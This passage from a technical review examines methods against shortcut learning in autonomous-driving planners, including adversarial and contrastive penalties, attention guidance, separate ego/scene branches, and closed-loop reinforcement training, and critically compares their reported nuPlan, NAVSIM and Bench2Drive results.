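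Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the current one. If successive actions have a correlation of 0.9, a representation that is independent of the previous action can explain at most $1-0.9^2=19$ per cent of the variance in the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the current action $a_t$ along with the representation. The adversary can then infer whatever the two actions share from $a_t$, so the encoder has no incentive to remove that shared information. The representation can contain the correct current action without helping the adversary, but a copy of the previous action would still let the adversary recover it.

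The full objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(F(e_t),a_t\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a prediction error such as the squared error. The first term is ordinary imitation. The last is the adversary's error with a minus sign, so training $D$ makes that error smaller and training $E$ makes it larger.

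The middle term is an information bottleneck. For each input, the encoder produces a normal distribution $p_E$ with mean $\mu_t$, and the decoder receives a random sample $e_t$ from it. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution is from a standard normal, which is the same for every input and so carries no information. The bottleneck therefore penalizes all information that reaches the decoder, whereas the adversary targets one named variable.

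The adversarial penalty has most of its effect when the expert's action changes, such as when braking begins, because those are the only times a copy of the previous action gives the adversary information that the current action does not.

Wen and colleagues tested the method on six simulated robots and hid the velocities so that a single observation was not enough. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, and higher is better. "Dropout" means dropout on the past observation.

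| Robot | Plain imitation | Dropout | Bottleneck only | Bottleneck + adversary without $a_t$ | Bottleneck + adversary with $a_t$ | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1750 | 830 | 2030 | 1629 | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 223 | 473 | 322 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 577 | 638 | 607 | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −80 | −70 | −55 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 283 | 962 | 1310 | 1296 | 2428 |
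| HalfCheetah | 820 | 406 | 1260 | 795 | 1250 | 1336 |

The full method beats plain imitation on all six robots and comes within 10 per cent of the expert on two. Giving the adversary the current action makes a large difference for Hopper and HalfCheetah but no clear difference for Reacher and Walker2d. The bottleneck alone beats plain imitation on five robots and matches the full method on HalfCheetah, so some of the benefit doesn't depend on naming the harmful variable. Dropout does worse than plain imitation on five robots. Wen and colleagues note that dropout was designed for nuisance information in a single input, while here it is spread over many. Because velocities are hidden, the policy also needs the past observation to infer how fast the robot is moving.

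For Hopper, they also checked whether the representation still carried information about the previous action, by training a new network to predict that action from the representation and the current action. The network's error was 0.0004 for plain imitation and 0.0060 for a policy trained with the adversary but no bottleneck. Predicting from the current action alone gave an error of 0.0050, so the second policy's representation added nothing useful. On held-out recordings, that policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was about ten times that of plain imitation (0.0095 against 0.0009). An engineer who looked only at this error would have rejected the policy, even though its reward was more than twice as high (683 against 293).

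None of these tests involves driving, and Wen and colleagues say that their gains with image inputs were not yet significant. The method would also need changes for a planner like PlanTF, whose target is an eight-second trajectory instead of a single action. The first points of that trajectory already show the car's current speed. An adversary that received the trajectory could therefore work out the speed without the representation, and training would not push the encoder to discard the speed. Conditioning the adversary on only the later part of the trajectory might work better.

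*Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information* (Seo, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes a more general weakness of adversarial training. A weak or poorly trained adversary misses some of the leaked information about past actions, so the representation looks cleaner than it is. Seo and colleagues want the imitator's action to be conditionally independent of the expert's previous action, given the expert's current one, and they prove that this holds if the representation has the same property. Their method replaces the adversary with a statistic calculated directly from each batch, which measures how much the representation and the previous action vary together once the current action is fixed. With suitable settings, the statistic's true value is zero only if the two are conditionally independent. They report that this method outperforms earlier ones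 on control benchmarks.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) changes what the network learns from past images, without using an adversary. One part of the network receives the image history and learns to predict the change in action, $a_t-a_{t-1}$. Copying the previous action does not help predict this change. A separate part predicts the action itself from the current image and the history features. Its training signal does not flow back into the history features, where it could restore the copying shortcut.

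Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that some information about the previous action may remain. If successive actions have a correlation of 0.9, for example, even a perfect prediction of the change between them has a correlation of −0.22 with the previous action. They report better results than earlier remedies in the CARLA driving simulator. However, they withheld the car's speed from every policy, so the experiment does not show whether the method would stop a planner from misusing a measured speed.

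### PLUTO's altered scenes

Contrastive training doesn't require engineers to name a harmful variable. They alter a scene in ways that should or should not change the plan, and train the encoder to treat the two kinds of alteration differently. Cheng, Chen and Chen use six alterations in PLUTO:

| Alteration | Should the plan change? |
|---|---|
| Slightly perturb the ego vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and steering angle | No |
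| Remove road users that do not interact with the ego vehicle | No |
| Remove all road users ahead of the ego vehicle | Yes |
| Insert a vehicle ahead so that the recorded trajectory becomes invalid, for example by causing a collision | Yes |
| Remove road users that interact with the ego vehicle | Yes |
| Switch the traffic light, for example from red to green, when no vehicle is ahead | Yes |

For each recorded scene, training picks one alteration of each kind at random. The encoder processes all three scenes, and a small extra network turns the results into vectors: $z$ for the original, $z^+$ for the scene with the same plan and $z^-$ for the scene that needs a different one. The contrastive loss is

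$$\mathcal{L}_c=-\ln\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\sigma\big)}{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)/\sigma\big)+\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-)/\sigma\big)},\qquad \sigma=0.1,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

If the encoder ignores traffic lights, switching the light leaves the vector unchanged, so $\mathrm{sim}(z,z^-)=1$ and the loss cannot fall below $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If switching the light instead lowers this similarity to 0.5, while $\mathrm{sim}(z,z^+)$ stays close to 1, the loss drops to about 0.007.

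The perturbed ego state is the most directly relevant to shortcuts, because treating it as the same scene discourages the representation from changing much when the speed or steering angle changes slightly. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two similarities, so once the scene with the switched light is far enough away, the loss does little to bring the perturbed one closer.

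The loss also acts on the representation, not the plan. The human's trajectory is the target for the original scene and for the altered scene that calls for the same plan. The scene that needs a different plan has no target, because nobody recorded what a human would have done in it. PLUTO therefore learns to represent a scene with a red light differently from one with a green light, but it isn't directly trained on how the plan should differ. A distinct representation is not enough by itself. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo-1.5 encoded an obstacle and still produced plans that ran into it.

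Cheng, Chen and Chen tested the effect of contrastive training on 280 nuPlan scenarios with non-reactive traffic:

| | NR-CLS | Collisions | Time to collision | Drivable area | Comfort | Progress | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contrastive training | 90.69 | 97.57 | 94.74 | 99.19 | 94.33 | 89.86 | 97.13 |
| With contrastive training | 91.66 | 97.59 | 94.38 | 99.60 | 96.39 | 91.30 | 96.58 |

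The paper calls the gain of 0.97 points significant, but it reports no repeated training runs, and three scenarios going from zero to a perfect score would have a larger effect. Higher scores are better in every column, and the planner gained mainly in comfort and progress. Three of the four alterations that change the plan concern other road users, yet the collision score barely moved and the time-to-collision score fell slightly. Any benefit from switching the traffic lights could easily fail to show in the scores, because nuPlan has no separate penalty for running a red light.

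Even a larger gain would be hard to attribute to the contrastive loss, because contrastive training also gives the planner an extra altered scene to imitate for every recorded one, and the ablation has no version with the altered scenes but without the loss. Contrastive training also takes 45 hours instead of 22. In the same series of tests, adding the state dropout encoder raised NR-CLS from 87.04 to 89.64, more than twice the gain from contrastive training. *CarPLAN* (2026) says PLUTO's contrastive training mitigated causal confusion, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

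### Guiding attention to marked regions

A third approach marks the parts of an image that matter and trains the network's attention to match. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (Porres, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) applies it to CIL++, a model that drives in the CARLA simulator using three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. The paper uses the simulator's exact labels for every pixel to make masks that mark vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within a set distance of the car.

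CIL++ divides its images into patches. Let $M_j$ be the share of the mask that falls in patch $j$, and let $\bar A_j$ be the attention that patch receives in the network's last attention layer, averaged over heads. Both sum to one over the patches. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{att}}=\sum_j M_j\ln\frac{M_j}{\bar A_j}.$$

If the mask and the attention are spread evenly over the marked patches, the loss equals $-\ln S$, where $S$ is the share of attention on those patches. The loss is 2.3 when they get a tenth of the attention, 0.69 when they get half and zero when they get all of it. Unlike the dispersion constraint, this loss specifies where attention should go. The network needs the masks only during training.

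The effect was largest when data were scarce. With four hours of recorded driving, the share of routes on which the car reached its destination rose from 16 to 65 per cent. On a conference poster, Porres and colleagues estimate that the method needs about a quarter of the training data to drive equally well. The table gives the results with more data, including those for two alternatives that supply the mask as an input.

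| Training data | Method | Routes completed (%) | Driving score | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | Ordinary training | 41 | 60 | 0.77 |
| 14 hours | Mask as an extra image channel | 42 | 59 | 0.78 |
| 14 hours | Image multiplied by the mask | 66 | 77 | 0.87 |
| 14 hours | Attention guidance | 79 | 86 | 0.92 |
| 14 hours | Attention guidance, noisy masks | 71 | 80 | 0.87 |
| 55 hours | Ordinary training | 70 | 36 | 0.51 |
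| 55 hours | Attention guidance | 73 | 58 | 0.70 |

An infraction score of 1 means no violations, and the driving score combines the infraction score with the distance covered. The 55-hour models drove in a more complex town, so their scores are not comparable with the others. Attention guidance hardly changed how often the car reached its destination in that town, but it led to fewer violations. The averages come from three rounds of driving with different traffic. Porres and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so it is unknown how much the results vary between separately trained models.

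These large gains in closed-loop driving may have little to do with shortcuts. The masks teach the network what cars, lights and lane markings look like, which could explain much of the improvement when there are only four hours of training data. It is also unclear whether the loss limits the network's use of speed. The output of CIL++'s attention layers has one vector per image patch, which suggests that the network adds the speed to every patch's vector. If so, the network would still receive the speed when it attends to a traffic light. Porres and colleagues report no test in which the network is given a false speed.

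A penalty could also make attention heads or ensemble members rely on different evidence, but none of these driving experiments tests this.

### When the assumption is wrong

The adversarial penalty needs someone to name the harmful variable, contrastive training needs rules about which alterations preserve the plan, and attention guidance needs a map of what matters. OREO needs none of these, because it hides groups of similar image regions whether or not they matter. The three penalties can be more precise than OREO, but if the assumption behind one is wrong, training removes information that the planner needs.

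The previous action can show whether a driver brakes for a red light early and gently or late and hard, which the scene alone does not show. Keeping this information in the representation can improve the planner's prediction, but it also helps the adversary, so the penalty discourages it. The planner may then average the two styles. The adversary also does not protect against shortcuts that nobody named, such as slowing because nearby vehicles are slowing.

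In PLUTO, the risk lies mainly in the alterations that are supposed to preserve the plan. Cheng, Chen and Chen count a road user as interacting with the ego vehicle if its future position overlaps with the ego vehicle's trajectory. If a driver stops for a pedestrian and waits until the end of the recorded trajectory, the two paths never overlap because the driver stopped. If the rule works as described, training can then remove the pedestrian, keep the stop as the target, and pull the representations of the scenes with and without the pedestrian together. This would teach the planner that the pedestrian is irrelevant.

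Mistakes in the other direction do less damage. When the car is waiting in a queue at a red light, removing the vehicles ahead hardly changes what it should do next. Contrastive training still pushes the two scenes apart, but the network loses nothing by learning a distinction it doesn't need.

Attention guidance can fail when the masks leave out something the car must respond to. In towns with single-lane roads, Porres and colleagues mark only objects within 20 metres. A car travelling at 13 metres per second needs about 21 metres to stop, even when braking firmly at 4 metres per second squared, so it must respond to a red light before the light enters the mask. But the loss discourages attention to anything outside the mask. The masks also have no category for debris on the road. The test with noisy masks doesn't cover this problem because its distortions are random, while a fixed distance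 limit leaves out the same objects every time.

The masks also include too much, marking every vehicle within range, parked or moving, although Roelofs and colleagues' labels suggest that most road users are irrelevant to the driver. A planner trained with these masks may attend to the right kinds of object but still respond to individual objects that are irrelevant.

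## Separate branches and closed-loop training as alternatives

Dropout, attention limits and penalties on the representation mostly leave the planner's architecture unchanged and still train it on recorded driving. On one view, these methods do not address the cause of the planner's dependence on a few input features. Tang and colleagues attribute that dependence to architectures that mix the ego state into the scene description, while Alessandro Canevaro and colleagues, in *DriveMLP*, attribute it to training in which the planner's outputs never affect its later inputs.

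### AdaptiveAD's two branches

VAD, the camera-based planner in Li and colleagues' false-speed tests, uses the ego state to build its bird's-eye-view map of the scene. Tang and colleagues argue that this lets the planner ignore the scene, because features that should describe the road already contain the car's motion. Their planner, AdaptiveAD, has two branches that share an image network.

The scene branch builds its map without the ego state. It detects road users and road markings, then makes a planning decision from these and the map. The ego branch builds a second map with the ego state and makes its decision from that map alone. It also uses the ego state to select the part of the map it reads first. Both branches receive the camera images, so the ego branch can respond to the scene too.

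A fusion module combines the two decisions. It starts from the average of the scene branch's map, so the scene can influence each decision's weight. In each of six layers, attention passes information between the decisions, and the module then takes a weighted combination of the results.

The final plan therefore still depends on the ego state. As a simplification, suppose the module averaged two finished plans with a fixed weight $\beta$ on the ego branch:

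$$\hat y=(1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{scene}}+\beta\,\hat y_{\text{ego}},\qquad \frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial v}=\beta\,\frac{\partial\hat y_{\text{ego}}}{\partial v}.$$

Separating the branches removes the speed $v$ from $\hat y_{\text{scene}}$, but nothing limits $\beta$. The imitation loss favours a large $\beta$ wherever extrapolation predicts the recorded trajectory better than the scene branch does. The module has to learn when to rely on the scene branch from the few moments in which the human driver changes the car's motion, and the same shortage of examples produces the shortcut in an ordinary planner.

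### Leakage through distillation

Without the ego state, the scene branch cannot compensate for the car's own movement, and moving objects blur in its map. Tang and colleagues therefore use distillation, training the scene branch's map to resemble the ego branch's map. This training could bring the ego state back into the scene branch.

In their supplement, Tang and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the effect is negligible, for three reasons. The distillation loss concentrates on the areas around moving road users. Leaked information could reach the plan only indirectly, through the features of detected road users. The planner also samples the map along the car's possible path, which is mostly empty road.

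This reply leaves out a shorter route for the leak. The fusion module starts from an average of the whole scene map, including the areas around moving road users. The supplement also reports no measurement of the leak. Training a small network to predict the car's speed from the scene map, with and without distillation, would measure it. But the leak is a secondary problem, because the ego branch supplies the same information directly.

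Tang and colleagues added the components one at a time on nuScenes. The second branch and the fusion module raised the average trajectory error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres and lowered the collision rate from 0.22 to 0.15 per cent. Distillation then lowered the error to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08 per cent. Two further components reduced the error to 0.47 metres but raised the collision rate to 0.12 per cent. The paper has no false-speed results for the intermediate versions, so it is unknown how much the separation itself reduces dependence on speed.

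### False speeds on three benchmarks

Tang and colleagues tested the finished planner on nuScenes with the four false speeds that Li and colleagues had used.

| Speed input | VAD: L2 error (m) | Increase (m) | Ratio | AdaptiveAD: L2 error (m) | Increase (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 | | | 0.47 | | |
| × 0 | 5.54 | 4.93 | 9.1 | 4.08 | 3.61 | 8.7 |
| × 0.5 | 3.05 | 2.44 | 5.0 | 2.41 | 1.94 | 5.1 |
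| × 1.5 | 3.22 | 2.61 | 5.3 | 2.74 | 2.27 | 5.8 |
| 100 m/s | 14.93 | 14.32 | 24.5 | 5.06 | 4.59 | 10.8 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that AdaptiveAD is markedly more resilient to wrong speed inputs. Its error in metres rises less at every altered speed, but its relative increase is clearly smaller only when the speed input is set to 100 metres per second. The relative increases are nearly equal when the input is zero, and AdaptiveAD's is slightly larger when the input is half or 1.5 times the true speed.

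The increase in error, in metres, is a lower bound on how far the plan moved, and by the triangle inequality the sum of the clean and corrupted errors is an upper bound. With the speed input set to zero, VAD's plan moved between 4.93 and 6.15 metres on average, and AdaptiveAD's moved between 3.61 and 4.55. These ranges do not overlap, so AdaptiveAD responded less. At half the true speed, the ranges are 2.44 to 3.66 metres for VAD and 1.94 to 2.88 for AdaptiveAD. These overlap, as do the ranges at 1.5 times the true speed, so for moderate errors the reduction is likely but not certain. Even at zero, AdaptiveAD's plan moved at least 59 per cent as far as VAD's. The results support a claim of somewhat reduced reliance, but not the paper's claim of "significant suppression" of the shortcut.

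AdaptiveAD's large advantage over VAD at 100 metres per second is the least informative result about ordinary driving. A planner that extrapolated from this speed would be almost 300 metres off after three seconds, but VAD is off by 21 metres and AdaptiveAD by 7. The test therefore mostly measures how each network handles an input far outside its training range.

Tang and colleagues repeated the test on NAVSIM and, in closed loop, on Bench2Drive. Higher scores are better.

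| Speed input | NAVSIM: VAD | AdaptiveAD | Lead | Bench2Drive: VAD | AdaptiveAD | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 81.2 | 86.4 | 5.2 | 44.35 | 49.47 | 5.12 |
| × 0 | 51.5 | 61.4 | 9.9 | 14.63 | 19.91 | 5.28 |
| × 0.5 | 78.5 | 84.6 | 6.1 | 41.22 | 45.81 | 4.59 |
| × 1.5 | 67.9 | 76.6 | 8.7 | 22.78 | 29.88 | 7.10 |
| 100 m/s | 22.1 | 30.7 | 8.6 | 6.14 | 9.42 | 3.28 |

If AdaptiveAD relied less on speed, its lead should grow when the speed is false. On NAVSIM, the lead nearly doubles with the speed set to zero. On Bench2Drive, it stays close to 5 points in three of the five rows, grows to 7 in one and shrinks to 3 in another. Very low scores leave little room for a lead, so these results don't rule out reduced reliance. But AdaptiveAD's advantage in closed loop seems to come mostly from being a better planner in general.

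### How far the architecture is to blame

AdaptiveAD's closed-loop score is also low for Bench2Drive. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, list VAD at 42.35 and their own planner, BevAD-M, at 88.11. BevAD feeds the car's current speed directly into its planning module, a connection between the ego state and the plan that Tang and colleagues removed from AdaptiveAD. BevAD-M's score shows that a planner can drive well on this benchmark without separating the ego state from the scene. The gap does not establish which architecture is better, because BevAD-M learned from different demonstrations and from more routes than BevAD's standard version.

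Holtz and colleagues found a different problem in their planner's architecture, which initially let it attend to every cell of a 100 by 100 bird's-eye-view map. When they hid the outer fifth of the map on each side and merged the remaining cells into blocks of 4 by 4, the Bench2Drive score rose from 66.86 to 82.62. The open-loop error barely changed, from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. Hiding the edges only at test time raised the score to 71.79.

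They suggest that the full map let the planner memorise distant landmarks and associate them with the expert's actions. The architecture evidently affects which shortcuts a planner learns, but this one came from the scene, so a branch without ego state could learn it just as easily. Compression didn't remove every shortcut either. BevAD-M ran a red light in 19 per cent of its failed runs, and Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion in some of these.

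### Rewarding the planner for staying near the expert

DriveMLP's planner is a simple feed-forward network with about 2.3 million parameters. Its inputs are the map, the traffic lights, the route, nearby objects and the ego state. It outputs a single steering and acceleration command rather than an eight-second trajectory.

In training, this network drives a simulated car through recorded nuPlan scenes while all other traffic replays its recorded motion. At each step, the simulator compares the car's position $p_t$ and speed $v_t$ with the human's, $p_t^*$ and $v_t^*$, and gives the reward

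$$r_t=0.7\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{3}\,\frac{\lVert p_t-p_t^*\rVert}{\lVert p_t^*-p_{t-1}^*\rVert+\epsilon}\right)+0.3\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{4}\,|v_t-v_t^*|\right).$$

The denominator is the distance the human covered in the last step, so a given position error reduces the reward less at higher speeds. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the human moved 10 metres and the car is 3 metres from the human's position and 2 metres per second too fast, the reward is about 0.82 out of 1. The episode ends with a penalty of 1 if the car leaves the drivable area, hits something or differs too much from the human's speed. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the network to maximise the total reward.

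In the red-light example, a planner that extrapolates its past motion and keeps cruising at 8 metres per second now drifts away from the human's position and loses reward at every step. After two seconds, the human has slowed to 4 metres per second and the car is travelling twice as fast, so the episode ends with the penalty.

Speed also has a legitimate use here. To stop in a distance $d$ from speed $v$, a car must decelerate at $v^2/(2d)$. With 16 m to go, the required deceleration is 2 m/s² from 8 m/s and 3.1 m/s² from 10 m/s. A policy therefore needs the car's speed as an input to brake correctly without guessing.

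Closed-loop training should help even a planner that has no shortcut. Suppose a policy makes mistakes at a rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations that experts encounter. Over $T$ steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $2T^2\varepsilon$, because an early mistake can leave it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the drive. If an expert corrects the policy in the situations it reaches, the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$. Canevaro and colleagues, who cite these results, argue that their reward has a similar effect because the recorded path is available for comparison wherever the car ends up.

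### The ego state under each kind of training

Canevaro and colleagues' comparison of planners with and without the ego state, mentioned earlier, gave these NR-CLS results on Val14:

| Network | Training | Without ego state | With ego state | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Imitation | 54.90 | 53.64 | −1.26 |
| Transformer | Imitation | 61.25 | 54.76 | −6.49 |
| Feed-forward | Closed loop | 78.79 | 90.38 | +11.59 |

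The two feed-forward networks offer the fairer comparison, and for them the ego state is useful only with closed-loop training. The contrast between the imitation-trained transformer and the feed-forward network trained in closed loop is striking, but these differ in architecture as well as training. The results don't include a transformer trained in closed loop with and without the ego state.

This pair is also evidence that the architecture is not the cause. The feed-forward planner processes the ego state, map, route, other road users and obstacles in separate encoders and combines the results only near the end. The usefulness of the ego state depended on the training, even though this design stayed the same.

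However, better use of the ego state explains only part of the benefit of closed-loop training. The feed-forward network scores 24 points higher when trained this way even if it receives no ego state, such as speed or steering angle.

The imitation-trained networks also perform poorly, both scoring more than 20 points below PlanTF, which learns by imitation too but uses data augmentation. Canevaro and colleagues do not describe perturbing the car's position for their imitation baselines. PlanTF's results showed that such perturbation can change whether the motion channels help or hurt, so the same comparison with a well-augmented planner might give a different result.

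Diffusion Planner, which generates trajectories by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, is a stronger imitation baseline. In *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*, Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) used Test14-random rather than Val14 to measure the loss from extra ego-state inputs, which *DriveMLP* puts at about 10 points.

| Diffusion Planner variant | NR-CLS, Test14-random |
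|---|---|
| Standard, without speed, acceleration or yaw rate | 89.19 |
| With these inputs | 78.65 |
| With a state dropout encoder (SDE) | 82.90 |
| Standard, without data augmentation | 76.53 |

Adding the motion channels to Diffusion Planner lowers its score by 10.54 points, and PlanTF's dropout method recovers 4.25 of them. Leaving the channels out therefore works better for Diffusion Planner, whereas in PlanTF the planner with dropout did about as well in closed loop as the one without motion channels. The 10.54-point drop is well above the usual noise on this test set, although the paper reports no repeated training runs. It is good evidence that imitation can make useful inputs harmful even in a strong planner.

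Ego state does not always harm a planner, though. *DiffE2E* (2025) describes a camera-based planner whose driving score in the CARLA simulator dropped when the researchers removed ego state from its inputs.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), which adapts released driving models to a particular vehicle, tests the closed-loop argument more directly. It starts from one imitation-trained model and applies reinforcement learning in three ways. The closed-loop success rate was 78.1 per cent when none of the input followed the planner's own driving, 95.2 per cent when only the ego state did, and 93.0 per cent when the camera images did too. All three versions used reinforcement learning, so the improvement doesn't come from replacing imitation with rewards. Much of the benefit of closed-loop training may therefore come from an ego state that reflects what the planner has just done.

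### Current scores

Canevaro and colleagues compare DriveMLP with planners that learn mainly from human driving. Flow Planner, another generative planner, had the best reactive scores among the earlier planners. The table also includes the rule-based PDM-Closed, with scores from Zheng and colleagues' results. PLUTO is again the version without rule-based trajectory selection.

| Planner | R-CLS: Val14 | Hard | Random | NR-CLS: Val14 | Hard | Random |
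|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 76.95 | 61.61 | 79.58 | 84.27 | 69.70 | 85.62 |
| PLUTO | 78.11 | 59.74 | 78.62 | 88.89 | 70.03 | 89.90 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.80 | 69.22 | 82.93 | 89.87 | 75.99 | 89.19 |
| Flow Planner | 83.31 | 70.42 | 82.93 | 90.43 | 76.47 | 89.88 |
| DriveMLP | 86.51 | 74.50 | 87.06 | 90.38 | 76.68 | 86.38 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.12 | 75.19 | 91.63 | 92.84 | 65.08 | 90.05 |

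DriveMLP beats PlanTF by 7 to 13 points with reactive traffic. With replayed traffic, its lead ranges from 7 points on Test14-hard to less than 1 on Test14-random. It leads Flow Planner by 3 to 4 points in all three reactive tests, but is level or behind with replayed traffic. Its larger leads with reactive traffic are surprising because it trained only with replayed traffic. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that imitation-trained planners rely on correlations between other vehicles' recorded movements and the human driver's actions, and that these correlations no longer hold once those vehicles react. PDM-Closed still scores higher with reactive traffic than any of the learned planners here.

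Other recent planners also learn from their own driving, as part of a trend in nuPlan towards closed-loop training. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) starts with a weaker planner, which scores 75.39 and 73.87 on Val14, and reports that after learning from its own simulated drives, the planner ranks first or second on every test among the learned planners compared.

The advantage is less clear in rare situations. On the 335 interPlan scenarios, *DriveMLP* reports 58.43 for its own planner, 58.47 for PLUTO and 61.82 for Flow Planner. On the benchmark's official set of 80 scenarios, DriveMLP scores 37.07 and PLUTO 49.27. PLUTO learns by imitation with state dropout and contrastive training, but it also receives reference paths that the other planners do not.

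### Simulators, rewards and sensor faults

Closed-loop training needs a simulator and very many simulated steps. DriveMLP took 100 million, which required about 4.7 times as much computing as training the same network by imitation. Canevaro and colleagues first had to rebuild the simulator, cutting the time per step from 366 to 1.6 milliseconds. At the original speed, the steps alone would have taken more than nine days on their 45 parallel simulations. Training took 112 hours in total on modest graphics processors, while Diffusion Planner needed 240 hours on faster ones for imitation. Computing time is therefore now a weak objection to closed-loop training for a small planner that receives object tracks.

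Closed-loop training takes more computing for planners that use cameras, because the simulator must also produce images. *AXE* (2026) describes closed-loop training that used 1,761 reconstructed scenes, 48 parallel simulations and eight high-end processors, even though it adjusted only a small part of the planner. *DriveZero* (2026), which is at the larger end for object-based planners, trains a planner entirely by PPO, starting from 922,703 recorded scenes.

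Letting the planner drive during training is not sufficient by itself, because the result also depends on the reward. Canevaro and colleagues trained the same network with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which also lets the planner drive in simulation but learns its reward from the demonstrations. It scored 51.74 on Val14 with replayed traffic, slightly below imitation. Their own method fell to 50.49 when they replaced its reward with the plain, unnormalised distance to the human. In a separate test, their method scored 80.08 without the rule that ends an episode after a collision.

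Rewards based on the human's recorded path, such as DriveMLP's, also don't work with reactive traffic, because that path would no longer be the right response if other vehicles reacted to the car. Rewards based on rules avoid this problem but cover only what the rules include. AXE's planner can drive through a red light because its training labels contain no traffic-light state.

Closed-loop training also offers no protection when a useful input fails. The simulator always supplies the correct speed, so training doesn't encourage the policy to check it against anything else. In Canevaro and colleagues' results, a planner trained without the ego state scores 78.79. A planner trained with the ego state and then deprived of it would probably do no better, since it has never had to drive without it, and would therefore lose at least 11.59 points from its original score. The loss could be larger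 if the speed were wrong rather than missing.

In a robustness test that added strong random errors to the steering and acceleration commands, DriveMLP kept a reactive score above 82 on Val14, while Diffusion Planner's fell to nearly 40. However, the ego state remained accurate throughout, and a planner needs an accurate reading of the car's motion to correct such errors. The result shows that DriveMLP recovers well from its own deviations, but the test didn't measure how it handles a faulty speed sensor.

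Input dropout could complement closed-loop training. Hiding inputs can create misleading targets when a planner learns by imitation, and learning from rewards would avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues used sensor dropout while learning from rewards in a racing simulator, but they dropped whole sensors and the simulation had no traffic.

No one seems to have published the equivalent experiment with ego-state dropout in nuPlan. Canevaro and colleagues came close by training encoders from PlanTF and PLUTO in closed loop. Reactive scores on Val14 rose from 76.95 to 78.26 for PlanTF's encoder and from 78.11 to 83.41 for PLUTO's. Both original planners have a state dropout encoder, but the paper does not specify whether dropout stayed active, and it does not compare results with dropout on and off.

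Such an experiment would need to corrupt the speed input as well as hide it, because only false readings would make it useful for the policy to compare the speed with the movement of the surrounding scene.
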